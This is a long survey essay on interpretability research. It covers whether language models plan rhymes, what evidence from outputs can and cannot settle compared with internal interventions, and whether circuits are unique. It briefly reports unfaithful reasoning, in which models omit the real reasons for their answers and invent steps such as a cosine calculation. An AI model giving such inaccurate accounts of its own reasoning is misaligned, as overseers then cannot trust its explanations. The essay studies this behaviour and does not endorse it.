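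A similar task with numbers suggests that small models don't fail because they don't know the noun. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1", but the smaller models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number almost every time, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to agree with the verb.

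Success on the article test is harder to interpret than failure, because the model could have learned a direct link from "financial records" to "an" without representing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen therefore used transcoders to look inside the models. They found that features for the coming noun were often active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had gone wrong. Multiplying the same number of random features did not help. These changes had little effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

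The noun features might promote "an" directly, because their directions resemble the one for that token. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the intervention. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, probably the ones that promote "an". They also consider whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case writing "an" would just be starting that word. They find this less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the larger models show the same pattern.

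Maar and colleagues found that steering a model from one noun to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", also shifted its articles from "an" towards "a". This happened in all 23 models, whereas the small Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study wrote only "a". The two results may be compatible, because Maar and colleagues measured whether the article became more or less frequent, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model's top choice was right. Maar and colleagues also used easier questions and began each prompt with two solved examples, one of which used "an".

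A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues separates planning from improvisation more directly. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Typing "is" into the prompt never produced "1", as it should have if steering had changed only the verb and the verb had then determined the number. The steering vector therefore seems to have carried the number, which influenced both words. The prompt was unusually good, however, and across all the prompts whose correct answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

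### Steering towards another rhyme

For rhymes, Maar and colleagues calculated the steering vector from the activations at the end of the first line:

*s* = 1.5 · (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

Here *m*₁ is the average activation over 85 lines in the original rhyme family, and *m*₂ is the average over 85 lines in the new one. They added *s* at a single token and let the model write the second line as usual. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where adding *s* worked best.

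In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, and it often changed the rest of the line too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's candidate rhymes, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word is weak evidence of a plan, because any model that rhymes has to get the sound from that word. Changing the activations there may have much the same effect as replacing "brick" with "rain", and even a model that used the word only when it reached the rhyme would then write a different ending. Steering at the newline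 is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own.

Maar and colleagues then traced how Gemma 2 9B uses the rhyme. They steered it at the newline and looked for points in the second line where its predictions changed sharply. Two of its attention heads turned out to carry most of the effect. To measure this, they ran the model without steering but copied in the activations those two heads had with steering, which is activation patching. They compared the logit of the first token in the steered continuation with that of the first token in the normal one. For the brick couplet, the difference between the two was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads patched. The share of the effect that the heads recovered is therefore

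(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%.

They did this for four couplets.

| Line so far | Without steering | With steering | Recovered by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

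The third couplet is the most interesting because the lines diverge after only two words. If the model used the rhyme only to choose the last word, "where" should have stayed the same. The two heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end. Four couplets are too few to show how often the influence comes this early, and the researchers chose places where steering made a large difference.

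The open models also seem to represent the planned ending less specifically than Haiku did with "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the target word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a particular word may develop only in larger models.

### A new rhyme in an unprepared line

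Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about rhyme in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels counted. They then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning.

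To test for backward planning, they took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written with steering, and removed the last word from each. They then had the steered model complete both. If steering had made the model choose earlier words that led to the new rhyme, it should have completed the line written with steering with that rhyme more often. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often from either version. Without steering, the models also returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines that had been written with steering toward the new one.

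This test is less sensitive than removing the first line. Steering can force a word into a line that doesn't suit it, as when Haiku wrote "like a starving habit", so a model that is still being steered may not depend much on the preparation. But steering succeeded well under half the time, so a prepared line had plenty of room to do better, and the results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models slightly favored prepared lines. Steering also changed the middle of their lines more than random sampling does, although the changed words did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach.

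The features that Hanna and Ameisen found suggest how a model can rhyme with so little preparation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end activate and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers activated these features sooner, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

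In a few couplets, the model prepared for the rhyme word over a short phrase. In one, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". Such phrases could explain some of the success on the regeneration test, because "in the" makes "night" more likely even if nothing else in the line does. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features of this kind in the middle of children's stories, and the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes adapted the wording, for example by writing "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

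### Rhymes that a probe finds but the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read at the newline with what the model uses there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word and tested them on another 200. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead, which is about the average distance from the newline to the rhyme word, did about as well as guessing common words.

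Taken alone, this evidence suggests that all three models choose their rhymes at the newline. Ma and Rui then tested this by activation patching. In one example, the first line ended in "fright" and the second began "and hoped that". They copied in activations from the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", and the model continued "someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme replaced the old one when they patched one token in all layers at once.

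| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching a single layer at the newline redirected up to 63% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B but almost none in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the last word with activations from an unrelated sentence had almost no effect, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the new rhyme.

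In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirects the rhyme in the early layers but stops working at around layer 30, when patching the newline starts to work. By then, attention has copied the rhyme sound to the newline. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the best layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

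A probe can find the rhyme at the newline in Qwen and Llama even if they don't use it there, because the newline can pick up information about the last word through attention without any later step reading it. Later steps seem to get the rhyme from the word itself. The near-zero patching results show that the newline isn't the main source in either model, but they don't entirely rule out a small role, because a model with two sources may use the one that wasn't changed. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B still planned fairly well when later tokens lost access to either the last word or the newline, though its regeneration scores were highest with access to both.

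Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching, and the rate at the best layer of Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, so the experiment can't show whether the rhyme influenced those words. It locates the information that determines the ending but doesn't establish whether the model plans the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen found that in stories, too, a probe could decode information that the model rarely used. They gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The text of the stories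 also did little to prepare for the animal, since a sentence about a "small, curious fox", for example, would work equally well with a cat.

### Small models and the carrot couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their criteria for planning require a feature that promotes a particular later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and must remove the later word from the output. No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it, and they took input from features for the sound and for being compelled to do something, as in "had to grab".

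The line itself also suggests this, since few people would finish "A tasty treat, a crunchy" with "habit" unless they needed a rhyme. But the criteria would also miss a model that prepared for a sound before it had a word, as some of the open models may do.

Nainani and colleagues found that the same model does plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. They set aside cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense. The results suggest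 that whether a model plans has no general answer, since this one seems to plan on some tasks but not on others that look similar.

Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) at first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B shared Haiku's planning site. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early decision that later layers don't correct. In one test, Jacopin gave the model a four-line poem missing only its last word, suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 at every token except the last, where it rose to 46%.

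This looks like the sharp peak that Lindsey and colleagues saw at the newline, but it occurs at the final token, immediately before the missing word. Adding "around" there changes the model's next word, so there are no words in between where the model could prepare for it. A July 2026 correction acknowledges that the two positions differ and that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models. Ma and Rui likewise found almost no effect at the newline in any model except Gemma-3-27B.

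Jacopin also tried six simpler methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching. All six failed, but similar methods have worked in other studies. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with steering vectors in models of similar size, and Ma and Rui redirected 59% of rhymes in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by patching the last word of the first line. Jacopin therefore went too far in the first version of the paper by concluding that transcoders are necessary. The corrected version limits the claim to the six methods as Jacopin applied them.

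### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions of planning. A model might store the sound of "brick" at the newline and use it only to choose the last word of the second line. Ma and Rui would find a causally active planning site at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen would find forward planning without backward planning, which by their definition is not planning. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvisation, because removing the sound would leave the next word unchanged. Maar and colleagues would be able to steer the rhyme, but results on the regeneration test would be no better than chance unless the topic or the length of the line helped. All four could be right about this model, though their abstracts would seem to contradict one another.

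The studies also differ in which positions they count. Maar and colleagues report successful steering in all 23 models because they include the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui also found strong effects in all but the smallest Qwen models. Their results at the newline differ much less. Both studies found a pronounced effect there in Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain this pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either Gemma model and doesn't use the newline. Some feature of the Gemma models' design or training may matter, but nobody has identified it.

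Researchers still disagree about how much the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found some preparation in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen found little even in Qwen-3 14B. The regeneration test can detect a small average effect over thousands of lines, even one that comes from a short phrase or from stopping at a convenient word. Hanna and Ameisen were looking for a line that clearly suits its new rhyme better than the old line did. Most likely, these models prepare a little, mainly near the end of the line, and the larger ones prepare more. Running the regeneration test on half-lines from the same Qwen-3 models would test this.

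Text alone showed that second lines tend to lead towards their rhymes, and it did so across far more models and poems than the internal studies of Haiku covered. With the controls for topic and line length, it could also show how early in the line this begins. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B both beat chance on the regeneration test, but one takes the rhyme from the newline while the other goes back to the rhyming word. The test did not reveal this difference, and probes had suggested that the two models were alike. Researchers found it only by changing the activations at each position.

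## What experiments on outputs can and cannot settle

Researchers usually confirm a claim about a mechanism by changing something inside the model and reading its output. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, cited the answer "Sacramento" as evidence for a "Texas" step, and lines ending in "green" as evidence for planned rhymes. A sceptic could argue that if outputs are good enough to test these claims, researchers could have experimented on outputs from the start. Each case seems to have a suitable experiment. The small transformer's logits contain its five frequencies, changing the user's hint exposes the invented cosine, wrong sums point to base 10, and deleting the first line of a couplet shows that the second leads towards its rhyme. If the sceptic is right, looking inside the model is convenient when researchers haven't thought of the right prompt, but never necessary.

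An intervention experiment also measures an output, but the experimenter changes something inside the model that a prompt can't change in isolation. In the Dallas experiment, the prompt still contained the word "Dallas" while the activations represented California. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt also produces "Sacramento", but the model would give that answer whether it first identified the state or had memorised a sentence about each city, so the output alone doesn't show which it did.

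The claim that outputs would have been enough is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that some decisive experiment on outputs exists, however hard it is to think of. A lot of research depends on this claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that behavioural evidence dominates the study of machine cognition and that mechanistic evidence, which it describes as the strongest kind, is scarce.

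### Different machines with the same behaviour

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the words exchanged so far and types the next line. Block argued that it would converse as well as a person while being no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent must depend on how the machine produces it.

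Nobody could build this machine, because the list would have more entries than the universe has particles. Block accepted this but replied that his argument needed only logical possibility. That is a fair answer when defining intelligence, but it doesn't help when examining a real machine. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that because physical storage is limited, a long enough conversation can rule out a stored list. Hector Levesque gave the example of adding twenty ten-digit numbers in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). A table of all such sums would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so anything that adds these numbers reliably must do more than look up the total. Levy and Geva used the same reasoning to argue that Llama could not have memorised its sums of seven numbers.

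Outputs can therefore exclude a lookup table when the possible questions far outnumber what a model can store. They have more trouble choosing between two compact mechanisms. Psychologists met this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like descriptions. John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide, because a theory about a representation predicts nothing until someone adds a process that uses it. Suppose that one theory has a mental code and a process *T* that transforms it. A rival theory can use a different code, provided that some rule *f* translates each item of the first code into its own item of the second. The rival's process is

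*T*′ = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹,

which, reading from right to left, translates the new code back into the old one, applies *T* and translates the result. Both theories predict the same response to every stimulus. In the same way, a calculator that stores numbers in binary gives the same sums as one that stores decimal digits, as long as each has the right rules for its own code.

Zenon Pylyshyn (1979), in *Validating Computational Models*, and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Distinguishing Theories of Representation*, objected that matching responses is too weak a standard. They argued that a theory should also get the intermediate steps right, and that a rival theory explains little by itself if it copies the original by repeatedly translating its code back into the original's. The extra translation might also take time that an experimenter could measure. These objections weaken Anderson's conclusion,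 but they rely on simplicity or on further evidence about the intermediate steps. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. For a neural network, the equivalent is its weights and activations, which anyone with a copy of the network can read.

The Clock and the Pizza are a real case of Anderson's problem, since their answers are identical and their logits can be misleading. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group that trained networks to add mod 23), presents an even cleaner case with two constructed networks. One has four noisy units that feed into one another, and the other passes its input along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, each output has the same probability in both networks.

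They also calculated how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. Let *D* be the information that one trial provides, on average, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. An experiment that accepts a probability *α* of making a false claim needs on average at least

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / *D*

trials. If *α* is 5%, the numerator is about 3. For those outputs *D* is zero, so no number of trials is enough. When the experimenter records a single unit inside the network, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. However, the two networks match only at that one delay. He, Wu and colleagues say that some other recording or intervention breaks every tie they constructed, so an outsider who could vary the delay might also tell the networks apart.

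### What response times told psychologists

Psychologists have nevertheless learned a lot about mechanisms from behaviour, mainly by measuring how long people take. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people two drawings of figures made of blocks and asked whether they were the same object or mirror images. The time people took to recognise two views of the same object increased linearly with the angle between them, by about a second for every 60 degrees. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people turn one of the objects in their minds. The answers alone would not have suggested this, because they were nearly always right.

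Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. If people stopped at a match, each extra digit should have added only about half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers, because "yes" answers would need about half as many comparisons. Sternberg inferred that people search the whole list every time.

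He generalised this approach in *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969), which introduced the additive-factors method. An experimenter varies two things, such as how blurred the digit is and how long the list is. If blurring slows only the stage that reads the digit, and a longer list slows only the search, the two delays should simply add up:

time = baseline + delay from blurring + delay from list length.

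If both affect the same stage, their combined delay will usually differ from this sum.

These inferences were reasonable but less secure than they first seemed. James Townsend showed that people could be comparing all the digits at once, more slowly as the list grows, and still produce Sternberg's straight line. He also argued that better experiments could distinguish this kind of search from one that compares the digits one at a time. James McClelland (1979), in *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes*, showed that delays can add up even when the stages overlap in time. So response times narrowed the possibilities, but psychologists needed new experiments to narrow them further.

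A transformer doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because it applies the same layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. Models that reason in writing use more tokens on harder problems, but the token count measures the written steps, which may not be the ones that produced the answer. Within a single token, the closest equivalent of a response time is the layer at which the answer becomes readable, and finding that layer requires examining the model's internal activations.

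In return, an outsider has advantages that Sternberg could not have had. If the provider releases the model's probabilities, the experimenter can see how close each wrong answer came to being chosen. The experimenter can also ask the same question 500 times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the answers, or stop the model halfway through a sentence and try ten different continuations. These advantages are large and explain why experiments on hints and couplets can show as much as they do, but they don't solve Anderson's problem.

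### Which experiment came first

An output test can settle a question about a model even if its design relied on earlier study of the model's internals. The internal study does not always come first.

| Case | Experiments on outputs | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasoning | 2023: Turpin and colleagues bias the prompt | 2025: Lindsey and colleagues trace the division behind the cosine |
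| Base 10 in language models | 2024: Levy and Geva analyse wrong digits | 2024: Levy and Geva train probes to check |
| Modular addition | 2023: Zhong and colleagues group logits by *a* − *b* | 2022–23: Power and colleagues see circles in the weights, and Nanda and colleagues identify the algorithm |
| Planned rhymes | 2026: Maar and colleagues delete the first line | 2025: Lindsey and colleagues find "rabbit" at the line break |

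Researchers who studied only outputs established that models leave out the real reasons for their answers two years before anyone published the cosine graph, so they did not rely on hindsight. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with different hints closely resembles that earlier work. Levy and Geva didn't need hindsight to suspect base 10 either.

For modular addition, knowledge of the mechanism came before the test on outputs. Grouping logits by *a* − *b* makes sense only to someone who already has the Pizza formula or something like it, and nobody seems to have proposed sines and cosines from the answers alone. The rhyme test falls in between. Deleting the first line requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so someone could have thought of it years earlier. But Maar and colleagues published it after the Haiku study, as part of a project to look for the same kind of planning elsewhere.

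Later experiments on outputs are just as strong as evidence when the idea for them came from studying the model's internals. But that origin counts against calling internal access a mere convenience, because a sceptic who says outputs would have been enough is often relying on a question that researchers got by looking inside the model.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John, says that John gave a drink to someone, and stops just before the recipient's name. The proposed circuit, the set of components that produces the answer, detects that "John" is repeated and suppresses it, leaving "Mary". This suggested that repeating "Mary" as well would cause more errors, and it did. Adding another "John" instead did not, and the model then preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The paper acknowledges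 that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Predictions about new inputs

An output test covers only the prompts that someone thought to try, but understanding a mechanism may help researchers predict what happens on others. For example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, even though its input doesn't state how many characters each token has. Some attention heads track line length by attending to the previous line break. The researchers noticed that in listings of code changes, the same heads sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead, so they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The model had given a line break a probability of 79% before the insertion, and the marker disrupted that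 prediction.

The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break, which usually remained the model's top choice. A few pairs, most of them apparently from code, reduced it much more. The reduction tended to be larger when a pair drew more attention from the counting heads. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was longer.

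An outsider could have discovered this by brute force, since the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, including the space, make only 9,025 pairs. But nobody had a reason to try any of them until evidence from the attention heads pointed to one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Every valid string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every invalid string failed both conditions. A model could therefore judge all such strings correctly by checking either the count or the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of these two kinds. The researchers then gave them strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong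 order. Some models used the count, others used the nesting, and a few with only one layer used only the first bracket.

Attention patterns on the familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow. In some models, an attention head picked out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These models usually rejected the badly nested strings when later tested on them. Outputs on the familiar strings could not have shown this difference, but testing the models on ")(" would have shown it immediately.

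The experiment also shows that a correct prediction about new inputs doesn't confirm the mechanism that suggested it. When Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of bracket-tracking head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. But models with the more common type got better at it. This type of head was a sign that the model had learned the nesting rule, even though it interfered with that rule on new strings. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already shown that many different attention patterns can solve bracket tasks almost perfectly.

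Forced attention lowered accuracy on the familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The models may have backup routes for these strings that fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, an intervention on ordinary inputs can fail to reveal a component that matters a great deal on other inputs.

Predictions based on a mechanism have also been wrong. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit for "Mary" and "John" on variations where the published algorithm should fail. The circuit still worked, using all the same components with some additional connections between them. The published account had identified the right components but had not fully described what they do.

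*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for inputs on which a circuit's behaviour differs most from the full model's. One circuit failed to match the model on a significant fraction of inputs, while a circuit for judging which number is greater matched it well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds that a good circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that circuits found by existing methods often don't. A circuit that gives the right answer where the full model goes wrong can't explain the error. All these checks compare outputs, so anyone who wants to use a mechanism to predict new behaviour still needs output tests to find out whether the predictions are right.

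### Many circuits for one behaviour

The sceptic can also reply that internal evidence is no better at singling out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two binary digits. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

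They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

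When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

XOR is close to a worst case, though. Apart from a little added noise, it has only four different inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. An account of the small transformer's addition has to fit 1.4 million logits, a much more demanding test. But a harder task doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained another network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour.

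Despite these results, internal evidence is still stronger than evidence from outputs. All 45,543 explanations fit the network's outputs, so someone who could test only the outputs could not have eliminated any of them either. Someone with access to the weights can run all the same experiments and more. But looking inside also lets people make more detailed claims, such as which neuron acts as the AND gate, and the usual tests are too lenient for claims that specific.

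Something similar happens in real language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change takes, using groups of 12 in three smaller models. Each riddle had two steps. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which in the *Lion King* riddle has the answer "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the first step's answer above the second's. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

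Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* riddle, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the results. Yavuz identified these pairs of subsets from the logits and didn't check what the model would have written.

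Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that suppressing neurons can weaken a model's preference for the right capital city even if those neurons don't represent anything about the country in the question. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions.

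Transcoders and sparse autoencoders add another difficulty, because researchers read features from a substitute for part of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. With a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, an average of about 14 or 15 of the 20 features remained when a single word was replaced with a synonym, but only nine or ten remained when another model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, because "culture" has both meanings. They acknowledge that the model itself may process the paraphrase differently. In their tests with GPT-2, even single-word replacements changed the next token 21% of the time. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model itself, but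 it is still a reason to repeat an attribution graph on several wordings of the same question.

### Claims that don't need a unique circuit

Two circuits can contain different connections and still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" should write "D" after a later "A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

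To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly separated those two mechanisms. The tests did not cover differences between features within a component, so the copying result applies only to whole components and their connections.

However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs vary little between examples or between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that guarantees the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the set of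 examples.

Researchers can also avoid claiming that a circuit is unique. The Dallas experiment supports the claim that a representation of Texas helps to cause the answer, and that claim would hold even if another set of neurons could do the same job. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable if they all help people predict and control the model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. That view seems reasonable when the goal is control, but someone who wants to know whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes them.

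He, Wu and colleagues show how to test more modest claims without trusting the search that produced them. They studied seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a country's capital. A typical claim was that a set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer in more than 90% of cases. To test it, they copied in the heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions it would likely need, and kept testing until the evidence met a 5% error limit. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

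The usual practice of trying candidate circuits on a fixed batch of prompts and reporting the score was much less reliable. In tests on GPT-2 models with 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16%.

Showing that no smaller set of heads would do takes far more work, because every smaller set must be shown to fail. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Doing so let He, Wu and colleagues establish the exact number of heads in some cases. Three models from one family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.
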